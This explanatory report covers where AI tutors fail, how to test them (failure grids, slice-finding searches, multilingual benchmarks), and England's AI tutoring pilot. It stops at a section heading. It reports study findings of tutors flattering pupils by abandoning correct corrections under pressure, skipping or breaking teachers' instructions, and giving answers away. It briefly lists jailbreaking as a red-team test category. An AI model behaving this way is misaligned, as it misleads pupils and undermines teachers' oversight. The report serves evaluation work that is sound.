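# Specifying the situations in which an AI tutor is unreliable and communicating them to teachers

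## What it means for an AI tutor to be unreliable in some situations

An AI tutor is software that teaches a pupil in conversation. It explains a topic, asks questions, gives hints and judges the pupil's answers. Many also report to the teacher on what the pupil has and hasn't understood. Most new AI tutors run on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and produces its replies word by word.

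An AI tutor can do well on average and badly in particular situations. It might misjudge answers in a language it handles poorly, or reject a correct answer because the pupil worded it oddly. A *condition* is a situation of this kind that can be described. A *failure* is a reply that is factually wrong, misreads the pupil, ignores the teacher's instructions or teaches badly. A tutor is unreliable under a condition if it fails more often there than in some ordinary situation, called the *comparison condition*. Somebody can test this by comparing the two failure rates.

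### The parts of an AI tutor

Tutoring software existed long before LLMs. The earlier systems mostly followed rules, using questions, hints and routes through the material that people had written in advance. Burns (2026), in *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*, points out that these systems struggled when a pupil asked something off the planned route. An LLM-based tutor can take a follow-up question in ordinary language, comment on an open-ended answer and write its next question based on what the pupil just wrote, but its failures are harder to see. When a rule-based system can't match an answer to anything, it usually stalls or gives a stock message. An LLM nearly always produces a fluent reply, and a reply based on a misreading looks much like a good one.

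The developer (the organisation that builds the tutor and supplies it to schools) normally starts from a base model, an LLM that an AI lab has already trained. The lab and the developer are often different organisations. For example, Pearson is developing a tutor with the AI lab Anthropic, according to Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners*. The developer then writes instructions, which are sent to the model with every conversation but hidden from the pupil. They might tell the model to be patient, keep to Year 9 vocabulary and never give the answer away. The developer can send course materials to the model in the same way. Burns describes a Harvard study in which the prompts contained step-by-step solutions, so that the model could explain from a correct solution instead of inventing one. The tutor may also have settings for the teacher, such as the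 topic, the level or how much help to allow.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) describes NUMI, a maths platform for American middle schools. NUMI offers short videos, practice problems, immediate feedback and worked solutions, with an LLM tutor beside the exercise, set up to avoid giving direct answers. The study randomly assigned more than 6,000 pupils in Tennessee to use the platform with or without the tutor. After a mistake, pupils with the tutor were more likely to get the next attempt right, though they took longer over it. A week later the gain was small. Among pupils who had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, those with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher on the type of question they had practised first, and the difference was only marginally significant.

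Not every product involves this much design work. In *DfE invites bids from AI tutoring pilot partners*, Kenney quotes former headteacher Libby Hills on the "huge distinction" between a company that puts its brand on a lightly adapted ChatGPT and one that has spent a long time on teaching design and safety. Some schools, by contrast, build tools on their own schemes of work.

A failure can start in any part of the tutor. The base model may be weak in Telugu. The developer's instructions may require the textbook term where a plain description would do, or the course materials may contain only one method of solving a problem when the pupil has used another. A teacher may have picked the wrong year group. So two tutors on the same base model can fail in quite different situations, and a good published score for the base model isn't enough to predict how well the tutor will do.

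### Why the input matters

Training an LLM means repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model predicts the next word of its training text well. The kinds of text that are most common in the training data determine most of these adjustments. There are many explanations of photosynthesis in standard written English, but far fewer by thirteen-year-olds who write half in English and half in Telugu. Other things being equal, the model's predictions and the tutor's replies are better when the training data includes many similar examples.

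"Similar" is a loose word here. LLMs apply much of what they learn in one language or subject to others, so a model can do well on a kind of input that was rare in its training. Labs seldom publish their training data, so a developer using a lab's base model often can't look up what was rare. An unusual input is a reason to run a test, but it isn't evidence of failure by itself.

To estimate a tutor's accuracy, a developer runs it on sample answers and counts how many it judges correctly. The estimate applies only to pupils whose work resembles the samples. If adults wrote all the samples in tidy textbook English, a score of 95% applies only to answers written that way. The tutor may be just as accurate with dialect, or much less accurate, but the test doesn't show which.

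### What an average hides

A hypothetical AI tutor judges short science answers. Out of every 1,000 answers, 900 use the wording a science teacher would expect and 100 use nonstandard phrasing. Nonstandard phrasing is wording that departs from the school's expected academic English: dialect, learner English, informal wording, or an unusual but correct explanation.

| Answers | Number | Accuracy | Wrong judgements |
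|---|---|---|---|
| Expected wording | 900 | 95% | 45 |
| Nonstandard phrasing | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 91.5% | 85 |

The tutor gets 40% of the nonstandard answers wrong, eight times its 5% error rate on the others. Nonstandard answers make up a tenth of the total but produce nearly half of the errors. The overall accuracy of 91.5% obscures this difference because most answers are ordinary, which keeps the figure close to the 95% accuracy on those answers.

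In general, if a share *p* of the answers falls under the condition, and accuracy is *a* outside it and *b* inside it, then

overall accuracy = (1 − *p*) × *a* + *p* × *b*.

The average therefore depends on the pupils as well as the software. In a school where 40% of answers come in nonstandard phrasing, the same tutor's accuracy is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 60% = 81%, not the developer's 91.5%. The average can also rise without helping the pupils who need it. If the developer improves accuracy on expected wording from 95% to 99% and changes nothing else, the developer's average rises to 95.1%, but the tutor still misjudges 40% of the nonstandard answers.

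These errors are also spread unevenly across a class. On average, the tutor misjudges about 40% of answers from a pupil who always writes in nonstandard phrasing, but 5% from a pupil who uses standard phrasing. If the tutor bases its report to the teacher on those judgements, the first pupil may appear to have gaps in science when the tutor has actually misread their answers.

Education Business' *Evidence gap on benefits of classroom technology shown* reports that of 56 reviews of research on classroom technology examined by one project, only four specifically included children with special educational needs and disabilities, and almost none looked at differences by gender, socio-economic background or other characteristics. A product can show an average benefit across such studies if it helps most children but fails some of them.

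### Why "AI can make mistakes" doesn't help a teacher choose

Many AI products carry a warning that AI can make mistakes. The warning is true, but it applies equally to all 1,000 judgements in the table, so it gives teachers no more reason to check one reply than another.

Say the teacher has time to check 100 of the 1,000. With only the general warning to go on, the best available method is to pick at random, and a random 100 will contain eight or nine errors on average. If the teacher knows that the trouble is with nonstandard phrasing and checks those 100 answers instead, they will find about 40. The work is the same and the catch is nearly five times as large. (The 45 errors among the other 900 answers go unnoticed, so a specific warning doesn't make the unflagged replies safe.)

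A teacher who gets only a general warning that the tutor can be unreliable could check everything it produces, but that would use up the time the tutor was supposed to save. A busy teacher will probably stop checking after seeing the same warning for a few weeks.

### England's AI tutoring pilot

This is quickly becoming a practical matter in England. In January 2026 the Department for Education (DfE) announced that it would develop AI tutors with teachers and companies, and that schools would have the tools by the end of 2027. According to the DfE's *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*, up to 450,000 children a year on free school meals in years 9 to 11 could use them. In April the government invited bids in a press release, *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*. By then the plan covered only years 9 and 10 (ages 13 to 15),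 in English, maths, science and modern foreign languages, but the 450,000 figure was unchanged. Up to eight companies would get £300,000 each and start testing in schools from the summer, under teacher supervision.

Eight companies won contracts in mid-June: Google, Pearson, Eedi, ElevenLabs, Flint, Learn Anything, Medly AI and Zero Gravity. Google dropped off the list within weeks. Kenney (2026), in *Google no longer helping government develop AI tutoring tools for schools*, reports that PA Consulting replaced it and that the government would say only that it doesn't offer one supplier better terms than the rest. Then the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was to run the programme jointly with the DfE. As of early September, it was unclear who would manage the programme, whether the tools would be chatbots, or how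 much supervision teachers would have to do.

According to the official notice for DSIT's *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, the contracts pay for research and development but not the supply of tutors. Schools will get the tutors through a separate purchase.

The evidence behind the plan is weaker than the announcements suggest. The DfE cited research from the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds trials in schools, showing that one-to-one tuition speeds up learning by about five months. Chantler-Hicks (2026) notes in *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research* that those studies were of human tutors, and the EEF's chief executive, Becky Francis, said that evidence on AI tutoring is "in its infancy". The EEF plans to run three randomised trials of pupils' use of AI in spring and summer 2027. Two will test general products, Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot,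 in their guided modes, so their results will provide little direct evidence about the pilot's tutors.

Teachers are sceptical of the policy. In a National Education Union survey that Kenney reported in April, 76% of teachers used AI tools in their daily work, but only 14% of the union's members in English state schools supported AI tutoring and 49% opposed it. *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* (Kenney, 2026) reports that human tutors worry the tools will lack human oversight. *Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools* (Downes, 2026) summarises the education researcher Ben Williamson's objection that moving from prototype to pilot to national standard leaves little room for treating AI tutors as open to public dispute. A narrower worry is that an AI tutor can meet a national standard on average and still do badly in a school whose pupils differ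 from the national mix.

Greece also plans to pilot a study assistant, called EduAI, that will answer pupils' questions, set tests, give feedback and point out where a pupil needs practice, though iPaideia's *Νέα εποχή στα σχολεία* gives no start date.

### Who knows what

Different people know different quantities in the formula above. The developer has the test data, or could collect them, so it can work out *a* and *b*, the accuracy outside and inside each condition, but it doesn't know who is in a given school. The deployer (the school, college or authority that puts the tutor into use) knows how many pupils are still learning English, which languages they speak at home, and who has special educational needs, so it can estimate *p*. The teacher sees the pupils' work, and may recognise at once that a strangely worded answer is right.

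At present, little of the developer's share reaches the other two. DSIT's notice describes the AI tutors already on the market as limited in scope and evidence, with limited public access to the research behind them. *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'* (Lucas, 2026) reports that a government-funded board piloted a review of the evidence for school technology and found most firms' claims "impossible to substantiate". A school that asks a supplier how well its tutor works for Telugu speakers may well find that the supplier has never checked.

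The pilot may improve on this, but mostly for companies. The government's Incubator for AI (i.AI) is building national benchmarks, sets of realistic classroom exchanges with clear scoring rules, to check models before schools try them. Its page *AI Classroom Tutors* says that "at this stage" the benchmarks are not meant to show schools whether a tool suits them. An online "reading room" will share the programme's findings with other organisations in the market, while each supplier keeps the rights to its own prototype. The DfE has separately given a consultancy £300,000 to develop national standards for how teachers should use AI safely, according to Tes' *DfE awards £300K contract for school AI benchmarks* (2026). Such standards could include advice to check the tutor's work, but they can't specify which work to check unless somebody has tested that particular tutor.

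Some teachers are also less able than others to catch a tutor's mistakes unaided. Israel plans to teach English with AI in 180 secondary schools, partly because 40% of its English teachers have no specific training in the subject, according to Ámbito's *La educación personalizada dejó de ser un privilegio*. This shortage is a sensible reason to want a tutor, but it also means that fewer of the people supervising the tutor will notice when its English is wrong.

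Teachers also cannot supervise the tutor by reading everything. Oreopoulos and colleagues cite an earlier study, by Pardos and Bhandari, in which AI-generated help produced learning gains comparable to those from human tutors, but a person had to check and approve each response. A researcher can arrange that for an experiment, but a teacher with thirty pupils talking to the tutor at once has to pick a few exchanges to read.

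## Listing the ways a tutor can fail and the conditions to test

Before a developer can test a tutor for unreliability, someone has to decide which failures to count and under which conditions. A simple grid can list the kinds of failure down the side and the conditions across the top. Each cell holds the rate of one failure under one condition, which the developer compares with the rate of the same failure in the comparison condition.

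The hypothetical science tutor misjudged 40% of answers in nonstandard phrasing, which fills one cell of its grid. Part of the grid might look like this, with something for a tester to watch for in each cell.

| | Nonstandard phrasing | Spoken answers | After twenty messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Rewords the pupil's point in textbook terms and gets the science wrong | Explains chlorine after the software transcribes "chloride" as "chlorine" | Contradicts an earlier explanation |
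| Workflow | Skips the teacher's check question | Passes over a spoken question and carries on with the script | Leaves out the closing summary the teacher asked for |
| Diagnostic | Marks a correct answer wrong | Treats a pause as a finished answer | Repeats an explanation that the pupil has already said makes no sense |
| Pedagogical | Corrects the pupil's English and never gets back to the science | Reads out a solution too long to follow by ear | Gives the answer because the pupil has asked five times |

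A test that only checks whether the tutor's science is right would pick up the top row and little else.

### Kinds of failure

Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *EduWild*, sort chatbot failures into these four kinds. EduWild is a collection of 1,726 conversations with 217 chatbots that college teachers had set up on Playlab, a nonprofit platform where the teacher writes the instructions in ordinary language. Many of the conversations are teachers testing their own chatbots. To study failures, the researchers used the 900 in which the intended users, mostly students, talked to one of 35 chatbots in actual use. They had the teacher's instructions for every chatbot, so they could check whether its replies followed them. They defined 29 failures and used an LLM, calibrated against their own hand labels, to record which ones occurred in each conversation.

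Factual failures include making false statements and marking against generic criteria when the teacher has attached a rubric. In a workflow failure, the conversation breaks down or departs from the teacher's plan. For example, the chatbot asks four questions at once and the student answers "yes". In a diagnostic failure, the chatbot misreads the student, for example by praising 7 × 8 = 54 or rejecting a valid proof because it differs from the model answer. Pedagogical failures include handing over the full solution before the student has tried, and withholding help for too long, such as by giving five hints in a row about a definition the student only needs to look up.

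The chatbots skipped a step that the teacher required in 53.8% of the 900 conversations. They overwhelmed the student with information or questions in 37.1%, did something the teacher had explicitly forbidden in 16.6%, and gave incorrect content in 10.1%.

The 53.8% figure for skipped steps may partly reflect students leaving early, since 28% of these conversations ended after a single exchange and a required step might be a closing summary. The figure also depends heavily on the instructions of five chatbots, which supplied 56.4% of the conversations. But skipped steps were still more common than incorrect content in a follow-up where 100 college students acted as users of the ten busiest chatbots. With each chatbot weighted equally, the figures were 43.9% for skipped steps and 10.3% for incorrect content.

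It's less clear how far this applies to schools. All the users were adults using chatbots built for higher education. Only eight of the 35 chatbots were mainly meant to help people learn, while the others gave information or helped with tasks. A developer can use the list of failures for a Year 9 tutor, but can't assume the same rates. A few of the 29 failures also describe what the student does, such as leaving before reaching the goal. These belong in a separate record, since a pupil may leave because the bell rang.

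Some correct replies also do harm. *SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pupil solving 3x + 5 = 20 who asks, "Is x = 2?" A good tutor would get the pupil to substitute 2 and check whether the equation holds, while a bad one would reply that x = 5 and write out a clear, correct derivation, leaving the pupil nothing to do.

The SafeTutors benchmark divides such harms into 11 categories and 48 narrower risks, in maths, physics and chemistry. It contains 3,135 single questions and 2,820 longer conversations. The researchers tested ten models that anyone can download, most of them now old, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. On the single questions, GPT-5-mini gave false or misleading information in 4% to 12% of replies, depending on the subject. Its harm rate was 66% to 73% in the category for replies that take over the pupil's own checking and reflection. These rates are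 high partly because the researchers added to each problem a request meant to draw out bad teaching, such as a plea for a shortcut. The results show that a model can do well on one row of the grid and badly on another, but they don't estimate how often these harms occur in ordinary lessons.

A tester can split the rows on replies to a pupil's mistake more finely. *AITutor-EvalKit* (Naeem, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) offers free software that scores a maths tutor's reply on whether it notices the mistake, shows where it is, gives useful guidance and makes clear what to do next. Teachers need a different warning about a tutor that notices mistakes but can't locate them than about one that misses them.

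### When the pupil pushes back

Another failure appears only when the pupil argues. The tutor corrects a misconception, then gives way when the pupil objects. AI researchers call this sycophancy. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) introduces EduFrameTrap, a benchmark for it with 360 misconceptions spread evenly over maths, physics, chemistry, biology, economics and computer science. A scripted pupil states the misconception with low, medium or high confidence, gets a reply, and then applies one of three kinds of pressure. The pupil may cite class notes or a teacher, plead not to be told they're wrong, or defend the mistake with advanced jargon that doesn't apply at this level. Testing every combination of misconception, confidence level and pressure takes 360 × 3 × 3 = 3,240 conversations.

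The researchers reported results on the 2,268 conversations they had held back for the final test. They tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are general models, not tutoring products. Each gave way about 14% of the time, but to different things.

| Pressure from the pupil | GPT-5.2 gave way | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced jargon | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
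| Plea for reassurance | 18.1% | 8.9% |

The failure rates also vary by subject. Claude gave way to jargon in 30.2% of the chemistry conversations, while GPT-5.2 gave way to it in 1.6% of the computer science conversations. GPT-5.2 did worst with pleas for reassurance in economics, where it gave way in 28.6% of conversations. Each of these figures comes from 126 conversations, so the percentages are rough. They also depend on the judge. One of the two LLM judges flagged none of GPT-5.2's replies, and the researchers settled 530 disagreements by hand. Still, the table is a good reason to be wary when a developer carries a warning over from one base model to another. A teacher who had learned to watch for GPT-5.2 giving way to upset pupils would be watching for the wrong thing after a switch to Claude.

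### Conditions

Eight features describe most situations a teacher would recognise: the pupil's language, phrasing, age and special educational needs; the subject; the input mode (typed, spoken or handwritten); the length of the conversation; and the teacher's settings. EduFrameTrap suggests adding how hard the pupil pushes the tutor.

Language and phrasing are the obvious conditions to test, and each needs a different kind of test. The subject also matters, although the evidence is often less clear than it looks. In the SafeTutors conversations, the downloadable models discouraged pupils from questioning or justifying what they were told in 26% of maths cases and about 78% of physics cases. But the maths and physics problems came from different collections, so a difference in difficulty may explain part of that gap.

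A student's age mostly affects the level of the explanation. Liu and colleagues list explaining at the wrong level as a failure, and give the example of a chatbot that explains division using limits to a student who has never seen a fraction.

Special educational needs are awkward to test because the model receives a pupil's writing, not their diagnosis. It usually sees phonetic spelling, a one-word answer or dictated text with no punctuation, and two dyslexic pupils may write quite differently. It makes more sense to test those features of the writing and describe them so that a teacher can match them to a pupil. Existing research is little help, since reviews of it rarely cover these children.

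The software has to convert spoken and handwritten answers into a form the model can use, and this step can go wrong before any tutoring happens. Fewer than one in ten of the EduWild chatbots accepted images, so its figures provide almost no evidence about handwriting.

SafeTutors is the main evidence that tutors are more harmful in long conversations, but it's weaker than it first appears. The average harm rate was 6 to 11 percentage points higher, depending on the subject, in conversations of five to eight turns than in answers to single questions. The rate of false or misleading information fell from 60.5% to 11.9%, while the rate in the category covering over-trust, dependence and emotional attachment rose from 17.7% to 77.8%. Those last three problems hardly have time to show up in one reply. The researchers also scripted the pupil's side to push step by step towards the harm, so the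 comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from that of pressure. To test length by itself, a developer would ask the tutor the same question as a first message and as a twentieth.

The teacher's settings can matter more than anything else on the list. One EduWild chatbot gave answers away too early in about 54% of its 113 conversations. Those roughly 61 cases made up most of the about 77 found in the whole set of 900 conversations. Another chatbot on the same platform held back help the student needed in 43% of its 35 conversations. A platform-wide warning that "the tutor gives away answers" would mislead teachers who use the second chatbot.

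The whole grid is too large to fill in. If each of the eight features had only three values, there would be 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations, and 29 failures would bring the grid to more than 190,000 cells. In practice, a developer picks a comparison condition, such as typed answers in expected English at the start of a conversation, and changes one feature at a time. The developer then adds the few combinations that will occur in schools, such as spoken answers from English learners.

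Fixing one failure can also make another more common. Liu and colleagues added extra instructions to the ten most-used chatbots and tested them with another 100 students. The average number of common failures per conversation fell from 1.41 to 0.49, but early answers rose from 6.0% to 9.8%. The rise could be chance, given so few conversations, but it's enough reason to test for the other failures again after a fix.

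### Finding conditions nobody thought of

Someone who lists failures without looking at actual conversations will miss some. Liu and colleagues took most of their 29 failures from earlier research, but they added two based on what they saw in the conversations, including the most common failure, skipping steps.

Reading a tutor's logs is therefore a good place to start once it is in use. *Interaction Readiness* (2026) applied a different set of codes to StudyChat, a collection of students' conversations with ChatGPT on a university AI course. The chatbot failed mainly by misjudging what a tutor should do at that moment, such as whether to explain or to prompt the student. It also tended to misjudge this when it lost track of what the student was trying to do. Checking only whether its answers were correct would miss both problems.

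Logs cover only the people who used the tutor, and they often omit the facts that define a condition. EduWild's users came in through anonymous links, which is good for privacy, but the records alone can't show how well the chatbots served students with dyslexia, for example. Logs can also contain too much to read. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes automatic monitoring at MagicSchool, whose products handle millions of teacher and pupil messages a month. False alarms came to dominate the flags, and the analysts spent their time on those instead of on failures that called for a change to the product.

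Teachers' reports can reveal oddities that no developer would have listed. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms, human tutors checked messages drafted by Google's LearnLM before pupils saw them. They flagged factual errors in five of 3,617 drafts. One draft had the Chinese word for "triangle" in the middle of an English sentence. The audit covered only harmful or factually incorrect content, so the count leaves out bad teaching. The tutors also read the drafts as part of their job, while a classroom teacher will see far less of what the AI writes and won't spot mistakes in a language they can't read, such as Telugu.

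In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make the system fail. Teachers aren't naturally good at this with their own chatbots. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026), which draws on more than 17,000 chatbot messages, argues that they imitate the cooperative student they have in mind and forget the one who wants a shortcut. Its remedy is to take the test categories from what past users actually tried: seeking answers, getting the chatbot to write their work, probing its limits, jailbreaking it and evading detection. The teacher then runs at least one test conversation for each. (Its messages come from the same three groups of people as EduWild's, so it may not be independent evidence.)

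These categories are all forms of misuse. A pupil who explains evaporation in dialect isn't attacking the tutor, so a red team could work through the whole list without testing that case. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that red teaming has no agreed scope or criteria, and that most of the testing is in English.

The remaining option is to have software search for groups of inputs with high error rates. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) groups mistakes by the kind of error, which helps with the rows of the grid. *ProbeLLM* (2026) generates new questions, finds ones the model gets wrong and clusters the failures. Because it searches for failures, its error rates don't indicate how often those failures would occur in class. Searching a set of marked answers is a more direct way to find conditions.

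### How a search for weak groups works

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes Slice Finder, an early program of this kind. It needs test items that somebody has marked right or wrong and labelled with their features. It then looks for labels, or combinations of labels, where the model does worse than on all the other items.

Say the science tutor's 1,000 answers have three labels each: wording (expected or nonstandard), input (typed or spoken) and topic (biology, chemistry or physics). The search starts with the seven groups that a single label defines. For each one it compares the group's error rate, *e*, with the error rate on all the remaining answers, *r*. It measures the gap as an effect size, which takes account of how much the results vary within each group. When each judgement is simply right or wrong, the formula is

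effect size = √2 × (*e* − *r*) / √(*e*(1 − *e*) + *r*(1 − *r*))

For nonstandard phrasing, the effect size is √2 × (0.40 − 0.05) / √(0.24 + 0.0475), or about 0.92. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The user sets a threshold, here 0.4.

| Group | Answers | Wrong | Error rate | Error rate on the rest | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonstandard phrasing | 100 | 40 | 40% | 5.0% | 0.92 |
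| Spoken | 200 | 24 | 12% | 7.6% | 0.15 |
| Chemistry | 300 | 33 | 11% | 7.4% | 0.12 |
| Spoken and chemistry | 40 | 12 | 30% | 7.6% | 0.60 |

Nonstandard phrasing clears the threshold, so the search runs a significance test to check that the gap is unlikely to be luck. The group passes, and the search reports it. Spoken answers and chemistry answers fall below the threshold, so the search doesn't report them but adds a second label to each. It then finds that the tutor misjudges 30% of spoken chemistry answers, a problem that neither label revealed alone. It keeps adding one label at a time until it has found as many groups as the user asked for or has run out of combinations.

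Testing many groups produces false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, eight independent tests have a 34% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95⁸), and a real search may run hundreds. Slice Finder limits false alarms by starting with a small allowance for error. Each test uses up some of the allowance and each discovery restores some, which keeps the expected number of false discoveries below a chosen fraction of the expected number of all discoveries. The search tests groups with fewer labels first, and larger groups before smaller ones, because those are more likely to be true discoveries.

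To test the method, Chung and colleagues corrupted the correct answers for chosen groups of census records and had the program look for those groups. It found them more accurately than a program that only clustered similar records.

Conversations rarely come with clear labels, so *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an LLM to write a short description of the skill that each test item requires. The program groups similar descriptions, splits each group into smaller ones, names every group and tests each for low accuracy. On a maths benchmark, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on geometry problems that use trigonometry. Because the descriptions are about skills, the method would probably find a topic that a tutor handles badly before it found a dialect that the tutor handles badly. To find such dialects, a developer would have to ask the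 LLM to describe the pupil's wording instead.

### What the search misses

Slice Finder can't report a condition that nobody labelled, and *BehaviorBox* (2025) points out that early methods generally depend on such labels. If the science data don't record the pupil's home language, the search may report a problem with Telugu as a problem with chemistry. It also can't find anything about pupils who aren't in the data.

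It also tends to miss small groups. In *AutoSlicer* (2022), the user sets a minimum group size and a maximum number of labels to combine. *Representation Bias in Data* (2022) describes SliceLine, which gives each group a score that rises with its error rate and falls as the group gets smaller. These rules are sensible for a developer who wants to raise the average, but they work against the three Telugu speakers in a school, who may never produce enough answers to reach the minimum.

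Slice Finder doesn't divide a group further once it has reported it. It would still report "nonstandard phrasing" even if the tutor handled informal wording well and failed on nearly all learner English. EvalTree handles this better because it keeps dividing a weak group as long as one of the group's larger parts does well.

People can also misread the results. *EvalTree* and similar programs name their groups, but *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that a model often does fine on the complete set of examples that fit such a name, because the program has picked out only the bad ones. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), a study with images, people who looked at the same group formed different ideas of what was wrong. One compromise is to have a person confirm which errors belong together during the search. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald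 and colleagues (2025) got competitive accuracy this way on some groups with only 2% to 10% of the labels, though they were sorting toxic comments, not pupils' answers.

Finally, the tutor can look unreliable on a group of answers because of something else those answers share. Suppose most of the spoken chemistry answers came from one class with many English learners, so that 30 of the 40 also used nonstandard phrasing. At a 40% error rate, those 30 would account for all 12 errors in the group. Speech would not have caused the errors, and a warning about spoken chemistry would send teachers to check the wrong work. To find out whether speech matters, the developer has to give the tutor the same chemistry answers both typed and spoken.

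## Testing a tutor in the languages pupils use

A tester can compare typed and spoken answers using the same wording. Comparing languages is harder because the answers have to be translated, for example into Telugu, and a bad translation can make a good tutor look unreliable.

### Why a tutor does better in some languages

An AI tutor is less reliable in some languages mainly because its model has less text to learn from in them. *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education* (Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) lists each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages widely used for training LLMs. English makes up 42.8%, Hindi 0.20% and Telugu 0.02%. Telugu has about 96 million speakers, so a widely spoken language can still be rare online.

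Script adds to the problem. An LLM processes text as tokens, which are chunks of letters that often occur together in its training data. A common English word is usually one token, but a Telugu word may be split into many, so the model has to build the meaning from fragments that are rare in its training data. Pupils who type Telugu in Roman letters also spell it in different ways. *Endukante* ("because") might appear as *yendukante*, which splits into different tokens.

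Little classroom talk reaches the web, so a model can learn from a lot of Czech news without learning how a teacher speaks to a twelve-year-old. When Gupta and colleagues read the tutoring conversations in Czech, they found that the models kept switching between levels of formality, which was distracting. They suggest that the language of Czech classrooms is probably missing from the internet.

### Four teaching tasks in seven languages

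Gupta and colleagues tested six LLMs on four tasks in English, Hindi, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu, Ukrainian and Czech. The tutoring task had 200 conversations, and the other three had 1,000 items each.

In the misconception task, the model received a maths question, a pupil's wrong answer and four possible misconceptions, and had to pick the one that explained the answer. For example, a pupil who says that the lowest common multiple of 8 and 4 is 4 has confused factors with multiples. In the feedback task, the model had to pick the comment that fitted the pupil's mistake. If a film starts at 8.50pm and lasts 2 hours 52 minutes, a pupil who says it ends at 11.02pm needs a reminder that an hour has 60 minutes, not 100. In the translation grading task, the model gave marks out of five to a translated sentence and to a copy with one word swapped for a random one. It passed if it gave the altered copy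 a lower mark.

In the tutoring task, the model taught a weaker LLM playing a pupil who had made a mistake in a maths problem. The tutor had the answer, but had to get the pupil there without revealing it. If *s* is the share of conversations in which the pupil reaches the answer, and *a* is the share in which the pupil does so without the tutor giving it away first, then

tutoring score = 2 × *s* × *a* / (*s* + *a*)

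This is the harmonic mean, which is low if either share is low.

The overall averages in the table are the ones Gupta and colleagues reported, and they leave out translation grading. Each of the other columns shows the six models' average score on one task with English instructions.

| Language | Overall | Misconceptions | Feedback | Tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70.9% | 96% | 41% | 81% |
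| Ukrainian | 67.8% | 94% | 36% | 75% |
| Arabic | 67.4% | 92% | 35% | 75% |
| Farsi | 66.2% | 92% | 34% | 69% |
| Hindi | 63.1% | 92% | 36% | 74% |
| Czech | 55.3% | 95% | 37% | 33% |
| Telugu | 49.7% | 90% | 31% | 37% |

(The overall averages appear to include runs with translated instructions, so they don't equal the mean of the other three columns.)

The models identified misconceptions about equally well in Czech and English. Their overall average was much worse in Czech, and nearly all of the difference in the task columns comes from tutoring.

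Mistral Large is the extreme case. Its tutoring score was 82.0% in English and between 65.8% and 75.2% in Hindi, Arabic, Farsi and Ukrainian, but only 2.9% in Czech and Telugu. In Czech, the simulated pupil reached the right answer in 105 of the 200 conversations, but Mistral had already revealed the answer in 102 of those 105. So *s* is 105/200, or 52.5%, *a* is 3/200, or 1.5%, and the score is 2 × 52.5 × 1.5 / 54 = 2.9%. The same model scored 94.5% on the misconception task in Czech.

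A warning that "the tutor is weak in Czech" would therefore be too broad. Teachers who read it would distrust the tutor's diagnoses, which were fine, and would not know to check whether it had given away answers. It would also mislead teachers whose tutor ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 70.2% for tutoring in Czech. A useful warning has to specify the language, the task and the model version.

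A tutor can also be bad in every language. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 27.7% for tutoring in Telugu and 22.1% in English, because it gave away the answer in most conversations in both languages. A developer who checked only whether scores were lower than in English would have missed this.

The language of the developer's hidden instructions also affects a tutor's performance. When the researchers put the instructions into Czech, Mistral's score for identifying misconceptions in Czech fell from 94.5% to 41.0%. English instructions usually worked better across the study, although the others were machine translations that the researchers only checked. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) cites the objection that testing with English instructions mixes up a model's grasp of the task with its grasp of the language. A school mostly needs to know how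 the product will behave, so the developer should test it with the instructions it ships with.

### Why a list of supported languages isn't enough

Cohere's Command-A model officially supports Czech but not Telugu, yet it scored 21.5% in Czech and 40.7% in Telugu on the tutoring task. Mistral's list of supported languages included Hindi but not Ukrainian, but the model tutored about equally well in both. A school relying on these lists would have expected too much of Command-A in Czech, and too little of Command-A in Telugu and Mistral in Ukrainian.

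A tutor that "supports" a language might accept questions in it but teach badly in it, or might teach the language to people who speak another one. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) covers ten African languages, but its model is meant for English-speaking beginners, not for a child who speaks one of these languages at home and needs help with science.

### Is it the tutor or the translation?

Gupta and colleagues used software to translate the questions, misconceptions and comments from English. They read some of the translations and found them decent but harder to follow than the originals. A model's low score in Telugu may therefore be due to confusing translations rather than a poor grasp of the language.

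The researchers didn't translate the tutoring problems, but that task has another confound. The simulated pupil was a weaker LLM, and if it couldn't follow Telugu, even a good explanation would fail.

Comparing models within one language partly avoids this problem, because they were all tested on the same translations. GPT-4o identified 95.2% of the misconceptions in Telugu, so the translations must have been usable, and Command-A's lower score of 85.5% is mostly due to the model itself. Gemini's score of 70.2% for tutoring in Czech likewise shows that the simulated pupil could often follow Czech. But the best tutoring score in Telugu was 58.9%, compared with 97.0% in English, and these results can't show how much of that gap is due to the tutors.

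The problem is worst in translation grading, because the "good" sentence is itself machine output. If that sentence is clumsy Telugu, a low mark from the model may be correct.

### Starting from local questions

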